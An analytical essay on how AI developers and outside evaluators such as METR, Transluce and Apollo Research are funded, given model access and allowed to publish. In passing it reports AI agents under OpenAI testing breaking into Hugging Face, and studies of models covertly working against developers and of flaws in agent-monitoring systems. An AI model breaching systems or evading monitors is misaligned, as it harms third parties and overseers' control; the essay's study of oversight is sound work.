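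Both accounts could be true. If a team takes on more work about AI's benefits, the balance of its output shifts even if nobody blocks a paper. A public list of planned studies would let outsiders see whether the company had dropped its work on harms or only added other work. Without one, they have to weigh the claims of anonymous sources against those of the company.

Cunningham now works at METR, according to its staff page *Tom Cunningham*. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI to work on AI policy at a nonprofit, had also wanted "more freedom to publish", but in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* he still called the company an exciting place for many kinds of work. Researchers who leave can speak more freely, but they lose access to the company's data.

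### The Anthropic Institute

Early in 2026 Anthropic brought three of its research teams together in the Anthropic Institute, an internal think tank of around 30 people, according to The Decoder. One team tests the limits of what models can do, another studies how people use them, and the third tracks their effect on the economy. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads the Institute. In its launch statement, Anthropic promises that the Institute will report "candidly" on what it learns and will use information that only developers have.

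That access is the best argument for doing such research in-house. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the available evidence comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases of information" by companies.

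In-house researchers can also start work while a model is in training, without first negotiating a contract, and they may be able to change the product. Anthropic hired Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, to connect its economic research to model training. A university economist who finds that a chatbot harms junior workers can publish the finding, but an economist at the developer might get the chatbot changed.

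Researchers can't influence a product without talking to the people who build and sell it. One possible approach, modeled on Rule 2241, is to let researchers share their findings freely with the business but give the business no control over those findings.

In May Anthropic (2026) published the Institute's research agenda, drawn up with staff across the company and with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose mission is to keep Anthropic working for humanity's long-term benefit. Wall Street's rule would allow such consultation if the Institute's leaders made the final choice, but neither the agenda nor the launch statement specifies who makes that choice, sets the budget, approves publication or can dismiss a researcher. Anthropic may have internal rules on these points, but outsiders can't hold the company to them without seeing them.

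In *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*, Field reports that Clark said he had "no concerns" about research funding. He may be right, but a successor could take a different view, and the company could still cut the budget in a bad year. As a co-founder, he presumably also has a large stake in the company, so even if the research team were strictly separated from the sales staff, someone with a commercial interest would still be in charge.

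Anthropic placed its policy advocacy in a separate team with its own head, which should reduce the kind of tension Cunningham described. The agenda also includes questions whose answers might be awkward for an AI developer, such as whether reliance on AI weakens critical thinking and who should have the power to slow AI development. Because these questions are public, readers can ask what became of them. But Anthropic calls the agenda a "living agenda" and does not promise to announce when it drops a question, whereas a bank must announce when it stops covering a company.

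### When a company measures itself

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human oversight. By this measure, Claude models led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic notes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its own models made the ratings.

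Biased ratings can still be informative about a trend. If the rating model had wrongly put a quarter of all tasks at AL4, regardless of what they involved, the February figure would have been about 25%. This kind of error therefore can't explain the rise if the same model rated both months in the same way.

But mistakes near the boundary could explain much of the increase. Suppose the model wrongly rates a quarter of the tasks just below AL4 as AL4. If such tasks were 3% of the work in February, the error would add less than one percentage point to that month's figure. If they made up 60% in August, it would add 15 points, and the true figure for August would be 11%. To measure the error, people outside the company could rate a sample of the tasks without seeing the model's scores.

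According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky. Some of Anthropic's other figures are simple counts. In August, for example, its online monitor blocked about one in 47,000 decisions by its research and engineering agents. An evaluator with access to the logs could confirm that number, but the number doesn't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed.

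It's hard to say which answer would suit Anthropic best, because a high figure would help market Claude but would also support the chief executive's call to slow the industry down.

METR has examined Anthropic's claims about itself more than once. For a risk report in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed its staff about their use of its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on AI research and found that the survey provided "little evidence" about the overall risk. It criticised the number of people asked and the framing of the questions, and judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

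METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between August and October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI has sped up the company's work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

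In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If coding takes up half of a project's time and becomes 12 times faster, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times faster.

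Anthropic's data proved more reliable than its employees' guesses. Its index of benchmark scores gave a speed-up of 1.9, and the company had already published an estimate of 1.7 alongside a new model. METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models. In this case, METR's outside check did not expose an inflated claim by the company.

Readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say that Anthropic had removed material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but thought the company had "made the right call", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

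### When the employer controls pay and dismissal

Banks still pay their analysts and can dismiss them. FINRA Rule 2241 stops the people who gain most from a favourable report from deciding analysts' pay. A large bank can follow this rule because managers outside investment banking can make those decisions. A developer that sells little besides its models has few comparable managers. Its executives all benefit when the models sell, as do researchers who own shares in the company.

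A research team's conflict of interest grows when its employer is about to go public. In November 2026 NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic planned to go public that month, in what could be the largest share offering ever. An alarming safety paper published around the time of an offering could cost its author's colleagues a lot of money.

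A developer could let trustees who own none of its shares decide its safety researchers' pay and dismissal. It could also pay these researchers entirely in cash and promise generous severance to anyone dismissed soon after an unwelcome paper. These terms would make retaliation slower, more expensive and easier to see. They would also make it harder to remove a researcher whose work was poor, a common complaint about tenure at universities.

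Stronger protection could also reduce researchers' access. Managers who can neither edit a paper nor punish its author may stop inviting her to meetings or showing her early results. A rule guaranteeing access to data would help with records she knows to ask for, but much of what an insider learns comes from colleagues who trust her. A board that wants to suppress a finding can also change the rules.

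## Whose money an outside institute may take

A developer can't dismiss a researcher at an outside institute, but it may be able to cut off the institute's income. Institutes deal with this in different ways. The AI Now Institute, which does policy research on AI, refuses money from companies. METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, may accept money from both under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, but it must publish the proportions. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly scheme, charges developers the market rate and explains why in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

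| | AI Now Institute | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money from developers | Refuses it | Refuses it | May accept it, but received none in 2025 | Charges fees, but refuses other grants and investments from clients |
| Gifts from developers' employees | Not mentioned | Refuses them | Accepts them | Not mentioned |
| Free use of models | Not mentioned | Accepts it | May accept it, and must say so in the research | Not mentioned |
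| Staff with a financial interest in a developer | Not mentioned | Removes the conflict where possible, otherwise discloses it | Recuses them if the interest is significant | Recuses them |

### What pressure each rule leaves

AI Now has operated as an independent organisation without corporate donors since mid-2022. Its money comes from foundations, which generally don't tie it to particular projects, so a donor who dislikes one study can't simply cancel that study's grant. The MacArthur Foundation, for example, gave it $2 million through an initiative called Humanity AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Funding Round*. AI Now can refuse corporate money partly because policy research needs no unreleased models and little computing power. An institute that wants to test a model before release needs access from the developer, even if it takes none of the developer's money.

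METR's rule used to be looser. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from AI company employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as those donations made up less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now can't accept any gift that an AI company employee makes or directs. This keeps out donors who would lose money if a METR report hurt their employer.

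But METR still uses "significant free tokens". Tokens are the fragments of text that developers count to measure and charge for use of their models. METR doesn't put a value on the ones it receives, though other nonprofits do. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, estimated in its *Financial Transparency* that the access OpenAI donated to it in March 2026 was worth $120,000. METR could price its tokens at the public rate for models that are on sale. An unreleased model has no public price, and no other donor can replace the access if the developer withdraws it.

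METR can turn money away because it has plenty of other donors. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a scheme that pools philanthropists' money. More recently, it secured around $71 million in commitments over six months, according to Business Standard. Barnes has said that METR's problem is finding researchers rather than money. When METR still accepted gifts from AI company employees, she wrote that fundraising was limiting its recruitment while pay at AI companies soared. A young institute in that position would find it hard to refuse gifts from people who are rich, understand its work and often care about it.

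Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Its policy rules out any funding that would give a donor editorial control or forbid a line of research. A donor therefore has no formal way to change a report, but can still stop giving. Publishing the percentages lets readers judge how large the resulting pressure is, but doesn't reduce it. Any institute that keeps accounts could publish the same figures, though it may find them embarrassing.

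The percentages depend on Transluce's definition of a "developer employee", which is someone who worked for a developer at the time of the gift. An engineer who leaves Anthropic in June and donates some of her Anthropic shares in July doesn't count, although her remaining shares still give her a financial interest in the company's success. METR's ban also refers to employees. Both institutes could close this gap by asking large donors whether they own shares in a developer.

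Apollo argues that evaluators should earn a fair market price, as they would in better-established industries. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, which removes the most direct financial pressure. It also refuses grants and investments from clients, so that they can't reward a favorable report with a donation. But clients can still decide whether to hire it again. Suppose an evaluator has five clients who each pay it $400,000 a year. If one of them dislikes a report and hires someone else, the evaluator loses 20% of its income, even though none of its fees depended on results. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn about this kind of reliance on a single company.

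They also point out that technical experts may come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares for some time. Recusing staff with a financial interest is therefore harder than it seems. A large evaluator can move a former Anthropic researcher to a study of another company's model, but a team of five may have nobody else who can do her job.

In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the organisation that provided its legal home, and becoming a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Apollo called the change the best way to pursue its mission of reducing extreme risks from AI. It can now sell shares to investors, who will want it to grow, and AI developers are the obvious customers. Its published rules, which predate the change, bar investment from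 its clients but don't mention venture funds that own shares in both Apollo and a client.

An outside institute can fund research through fees only if somebody wants to buy it. A developer may pay to have its model tested for scheming, especially if regulators or customers expect such a test. It is less likely to commission a study of how its chatbot affects lonely teenagers.

### If the most interested funder left

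According to Transluce's figures, Anthropic employees gave 32% of its revenue in 2025. If they all stopped giving, Transluce would have to cut its budget by about a third or persuade its other funders to give 47% more. If OpenAI employees, who gave another 6%, also stopped, the remaining funders would have to give 61% more to make up the loss.

Donors are unlikely to all leave over one report, so the risk of offending them depends on how many there are, which Transluce's policy doesn't state. If 16 Anthropic employees each gave 2% of its income, Transluce could risk offending any one of them, but it would be much harder to risk offending a single person who gave 32%. Donors who work for the same company may also cut their gifts at the same time without consulting each other, because much of their wealth is in the same shares. If Anthropic's value halved and they gave half as much, Transluce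 would lose 16% of its income, whatever it had published.

The same money could also make Transluce harsher on other developers, since Anthropic employees may gain when OpenAI's model does badly. When Transluce publishes findings about a model, its policy requires it to disclose money from employees of the model's developer and of that developer's immediate competitors.

Outsiders can't do this calculation for METR. Under its own rules, it takes no direct income from developers, but it names its supporters without saying how much each one gave. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts subjects, including funding, into six levels of confidentiality, the lowest of which is public. Some donors may have good reasons for privacy, but a research nonprofit can publish a good deal more. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, lists every donation of $70,000 or more in *Our funding*,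 including $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

This kind of income can change abruptly. Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter article. Redwood's tax filing doesn't explain the fall, and it doesn't necessarily mean that a donor withdrew. American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the first year, so they may report little revenue the next year. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and still had assets of $6.5 million, enough for more than two years at that rate.

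Cash reserves may protect an institute better than a ban on certain donors. If Transluce had a year's spending in the bank and lost its Anthropic donors, it could keep its full budget for about three years while it looked for new ones.

### Donors who own part of a developer

None of the four institutes' published rules bars money from an independent foundation that owns shares in a developer. This omission matters because several foundations bought shares in Anthropic in 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold most of its stake. The Ford Foundation spent $5 million, Omidyar Network $1.5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. Omidyar Network (2024) described its purchase as support for safe and responsible AI.

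These were tiny stakes in an $884 million sale. A post quoted by Unchained calculated that the sale price valued Anthropic at about $16.6 billion. In May 2026, investors valued it at $965 billion, about 58 times as much. If Ford has kept its shares, they could be worth up to $290 million, before dilution from new shares. A foundation can therefore acquire a serious financial interest in a developer just by keeping a small investment. AI Now lists its supporters on its website, so readers can check them for holdings like these.

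METR thanks "individuals from Jane Street", a trading firm. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* cites court documents showing that Jane Street agreed to buy nearly $100 million of the shares. Unchained reports that the firm's head of quantitative research was buying another $20 million of them for himself. METR doesn't say which people at the firm have supported it, so we can only guess whether they own any of the shares.

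Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, is a clearer case. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on its rating method. Anthropic consistently comes first, but SaferAI has twice lowered its score, from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which is hard to explain as a favour to Tallinn. SaferAI publishes its method, so a sceptic can check whether Anthropic deserves to be first. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, it does not publish a conflict-of-interest policy.

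Tallinn also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given away $150 million since 2019. METR lists grants recommended by the fund among its sources of money, so it has a documented financial link to Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The size of the gifts is not public.

The largest funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The newsletter estimates that the two have directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30 to 40% of the funding it could trace. The same article later gives $336 million as Coefficient's total for all causes since 2011. That can't be right, because Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* implies a total of nearly $4 billion. The 30 to 40% estimate may still be sound, but it is rough.

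A funder of that size can shape a field without pressuring anyone. The founder of Coordinal Research, a safety project that closed, wrote that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He had reason to be resentful, because Coefficient had turned down his request for $1 million. But his complaint fits Holman and Bruner's account of the heart drugs, in which companies changed a field's findings by choosing whom to fund.

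### The charges against METR

On September 14, 2026, two days after Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators at Anthropic, the Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He claimed that METR depended on the growth of Anthropic's share price and called for a Congressional investigation. Nearly 5 million people had viewed the post by the time Protos covered it. Protos said it had not checked whether the claims were true. The table compares Bass's main claims with the public record.

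| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into a foundation | Moskovitz confirms this. |
| The shares are worth more than $7.7 billion | Forbes estimated a stake of at most 0.8%, which would be worth $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May valuation. This is an upper limit. |
| They make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio | The foundation's latest tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets and does not name Anthropic. |
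| Good Ventures pays for METR through the groups it funds | Coefficient's predecessor gave METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022. METR names neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures among its current supporters, though its list is incomplete. |
| METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" | METR states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Bass describes an indirect link through donors, not a payment. |

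Bass's claim about the portfolio doesn't follow from the filing. If the $10.1 billion leaves out the Anthropic shares, adding them at $7.7 billion would make them 43% of the total. If it includes them at $500 million, Forbes's estimate in November 2025, they would now make up 45%. Good Ventures' other assets have no doubt changed in value too, so a majority is possible, but nobody has shown it. Even 43% would be a very large share to hold in one company.

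Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the shares had not gone to his organisation. This is a narrow defence, because Coefficient advises Good Ventures on how to spend its money.

METR's published rules address the criticism about payment but not the one about indirect dependence. According to Protos, METR's conflict-of-interest policy adds only that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". A list of donors and the amounts they gave would show how much METR relies on people and foundations that own AI shares.

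Even if METR received money from Good Ventures, it would have little to gain from protecting Anthropic's share price. Suppose an alarming METR report cut Anthropic's value by 1%. A $7.7 billion stake would lose $77 million. A foundation that gives away 5% of its assets each year would then have $3.85 million less to give annually. If METR received 1% of the foundation's grants, it would lose $38,500 a year, which is trivial for an organisation with $71 million in new commitments. An angry donor could do far more damage by cancelling a whole grant, but Bass offers no evidence that anyone has threatened this.

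His argument also implies that METR would play down the dangers of Anthropic's models if it needs Anthropic to prosper, but exaggerate them if it is part of what he calls an "AI Doom Machine". He could then read a mild report as a favour to Anthropic and an alarming one as publicity for it, so no report would count against his argument. METR's record is mixed. It criticised Anthropic's staff survey in early 2026 but later produced an estimate of Anthropic's progress that was close to the company's own.

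Bass has better evidence for his claim about journalism, in which he accuses the same donors of paying for alarming coverage through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Coefficient's records show two grants to Tarbell worth $3.7 million. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says donors have no control over its reporting. Transformer, one of Tarbell's publications, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, including in its article about where Anthropic employees' money will go.

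Some of the numbers in this dispute have grown as people repeated them. Protos doubled METR's $71 million of commitments over six months to get "annualized funding commitments of $142M". This assumes that METR will keep raising money at the same rate, and some of the pledges may cover several years of work. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, which draws on nonprofits' financial records, puts METR's annual revenue at $13.6 million and its expenses at $8.2 million.

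In November, Bak-Coleman (2026) made a more careful version of the case in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. The AI Evaluator Forum had called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". He mapped its twelve members' ties to AI companies and to charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and many of whose donors worry about AI. He found that staff moved between the evaluators, the companies and the charities. The head of the evaluator Guidelight, for instance, had worked at OpenAI and at one of those charities.

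Bak-Coleman's argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a foundation that held oil shares paid for the inspectors. He also quotes METR's own test, which is whether a "reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust an assessment materially less after reading all the details of a conflict.

But that reasonable person would want to know how strong each tie is, which is hard to tell from a map that shows someone's old job at OpenAI and a third of an institute's income as one line each. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to help build the map and asks readers to report mistakes. His comparison with oil also leaves out the donors' fear of AI, which works against the developers' interests, whereas nobody supposes that oil investors fund inspectors because they fear oil.

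### Pooled funds, governments and other donors

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare this to the fees that large American companies pay their auditors. As a warning, they cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

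Pooled funding makes an evaluator less dependent on any one company. Suppose five developers each pay $20 million into a fund, and an institute receives $5 million from it. If one developer leaves in anger at the institute's report, and the fund cuts every grant by the same proportion, the institute loses $1 million. If that developer had been paying the institute directly, the institute would have lost all $5 million.

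The developers could still threaten to leave together, and they might press the fund to set entry requirements that exclude an evaluator they find inconvenient. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. But they want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, to recruit the founding members and provide the initial money. The fund would be safer if a law fixed the contributions and the developers had no vote on which evaluators qualified.

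They also suggest that evaluators who work with a single company should rotate after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in the UK must. Rotation makes sense in accounting, which has plenty of auditors, but few people are qualified to evaluate AI systems. METR had about 35 employees when Barnes described her difficulty in hiring. Under a rotation rule, a developer might have to replace an experienced evaluator with one that is still learning.

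Governments could pay instead. METR already receives money from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. A government doesn't lose sales when a model fails a test, but it may want its own country's developers to win, or use their models itself. Its priorities can also change at an election. Public money isn't always separate from private money, either. The US National Science Foundation's $10.9 million programme on AI safety was a partnership with Coefficient's predecessor, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, a public funder helped only when it ignored the work that companies had paid for, so an agency that backed the most established institutes might repeat the private donors' choices.

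The remaining possibility is philanthropists with no stake in AI, though strictly speaking there are hardly any, because an ordinary index fund contains shares in Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Transluce's policy reasonably distinguishes such diversified funds from investments tied directly to one company. METR has found several large foundations that meet this standard and are outside the usual circle of AI donors, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts. But finding such funders takes time and a reputation, and foundations that know little about AI may follow the advice of those that know more.

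Donors who own AI shares could reduce the pressure on an institute without selling the shares. They could commit money for five years at a time, with no right to withdraw it over a finding, and let the institute build up reserves. They could still choose institutes that share their views, but an institute would risk less by publishing findings they dislike.

This matters more as Anthropic's wealth reaches charities. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their fortunes, which Transformer valued at about $37.8 billion in total when the company was worth $380 billion. At the May valuation of $965 billion, the same holdings would be worth about $96 billion. METR's rule bars gifts that the founders make or direct while they work at Anthropic. It is less clear whether the rule would apply to a foundation that they endowed and left others to run.

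In October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), the stake would be worth about $48 billion, and the announcement did not state how the fund would be governed. Transluce's policy treats a foundation as a developer if substantially the same people govern the foundation and the developer, and names the OpenAI Foundation as an example. Transluce would therefore have to report the new fund's grants as developer money if Anthropic's directors ran it, but could leave them out of that figure if an independent board did, even though the fund's wealth would still rise and fall with Anthropic's.

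## Access to models and the right to publish

METR takes no money from developers, but it needs their permission to study unreleased models. Developers decide what an evaluator can see, how long its access lasts and whether it gets access again.

Lack of time can limit an investigation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI first gave two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit two days on site to investigate, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had too much material to read themselves in that time, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called "significantly worse" than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that these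 agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

An evaluator's hope of being invited back is harder to observe. Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of renewing an evaluator's access each year. The evaluator can then expect nine more renewals on average. If a harsh report lowers the yearly chance to 80%, that average falls to four. A modest loss of goodwill would remove more than half of the evaluator's expected future work with the developer, even if nobody made a threat.

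METR's experience with Anthropic is evidence against this worry. In May 2026, METR published both the original and updated versions of its unfavourable review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, and explained how they differed. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other outside evaluator. But METR is well known, and a developer that dropped it after a critical report would attract attention. A small evaluator has less protection, and if it softened a report to keep its access, outsiders would probably never find out.

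### What a publication agreement has to settle

The scope of an assessment determines which findings are possible. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check how a developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions follow, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods. If a developer asks an evaluator only to confirm that its model passed a test of weapons knowledge, the evaluator may never learn that the model deceives its users.

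An assessment can also cover a company instead of a single model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether developers' internal AI agents could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independent of public releases, so the time evaluators have need not depend on a launch date.

Confidentiality terms govern what evaluators may share, even with their own colleagues. Developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and the worry has some basis. METR's *Updates* discloses that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Reuters reports that negotiators discussed having a developer's employees observe the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working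 at another at the same time. But engineers are less likely to speak frankly when a developer's employee is observing, and an evaluator who can work with only one developer at a time has more to lose by offending it.

The developer usually reads a draft before publication to check for errors and confidential information. Without a deadline, it can delay a report indefinitely by reading slowly. Even with a 30-day deadline, if the developer receives the draft on May 25 and launches the model on June 1, customers could be using the model for more than three weeks before they can read the findings.

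The agreement should also restrict what the developer can change during this review. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises Reuters' reporting, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public data. The researchers said the main conclusions were unaffected. Removing secrets is a legitimate purpose of such a review, but adjusting the tone, as a Google manager asked the company's own scientists to do in 2020, is not.

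Both sides can agree on a short list of permitted redactions before the work starts. Even a short list can remove important safety information, because the same fact may be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, knowing how much computing power was used to train a model lets a rival work out what it cost and helps a safety researcher estimate how capable the next one will be.

An evaluator also needs the right to say that something is missing. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model and judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope. Readers who can't see the missing passages at least have an outsider's opinion of the cuts. METR can't give such an opinion on documents it hasn't read, so withholding a whole document is more damaging than redacting it.

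The agreement could name a retired judge or an independent lawyer to settle disputes over publication by reading both versions and ruling within two weeks. If the developer decided, the evaluator could only protest, and letting the evaluator decide would risk a leak that the developer can't undo.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment, the effort to make models act as intended, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

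The six evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (their technical design). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic will generally try to share the architecture when the stakes justify it, after internal approval.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction, but it can't reveal the redacted material or overrule Anthropic. Anthropic can therefore remove important evidence from a report, as it did from METR's autumn assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research.

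The six also work apart from the rest of METR. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the group's work. This reduces the risk of leaks but also prevents most of their colleagues from checking the group's conclusions against the evidence.

Anthropic says it wants evaluators to have expertise, independence, deep access and freedom to publish. It defines independence as having no stake in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR can meet the financial part of this standard, but an evaluator that works on Anthropic's hardware in its offices can't fully meet the operational part.

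Other evaluators will get less under the three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge publicly | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

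SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship with the company. A new evaluator may misread results or accidentally reveal something dangerous. But Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to please the company it is assessing.

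A right of approval can distort the public record even if every published report is accurate. Suppose first-tier evaluators write ten reports, four of them unfavourable, and Anthropic approves all six favourable reports but only two of the unfavourable ones. Then 75% of the published reports would be favourable, compared with 60% of those written. Anthropic might never refuse permission, but readers can't check. It could reassure them by announcing each review when it begins, so that they would notice if a report never appeared.

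### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On November 16, the company announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes these agreements as the first phase of OpenAI's plans.

Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether its models could covertly work against their developers and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience will be OpenAI's own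 researchers.

This is much less access than an employee has. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, notes that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams and chooses which employees they can speak to. The newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the projects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but points out that the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Four teams could each do thorough work on their own question without anyone learning whether, say, managers had overruled a safety warning.

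OpenAI acknowledges that METR's project is narrower than METR had proposed. It says it wrote its procedures with input from the evaluators, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the field has no standard terms yet. It also plans a second assessment by Transluce in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

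Apollo has better terms for publication than for access. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess. Transluce has weaker publication terms, since it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders have no other way of examining.

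Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This is reasonable because one engineer may be mistaken about how a system works. But if OpenAI refuses to attest to an accurate warning, Apollo can report only the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI might also guess who gave the warning, since it chose the people Apollo interviewed.

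Employees have recent reason to be cautious. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak, the main technical contact for METR, said OpenAI had told him verbally that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property.

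OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (full statement in ETV Bharat, *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'*, 2026). OpenAI says it generally keeps such cases private, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI's account is right, its remaining employees may become more guarded with evaluators if they don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong. A written list of what employees may tell evaluators would help.

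Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI didn't end the relationship. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The November agreement followed, though its scope was narrower than METR wanted.

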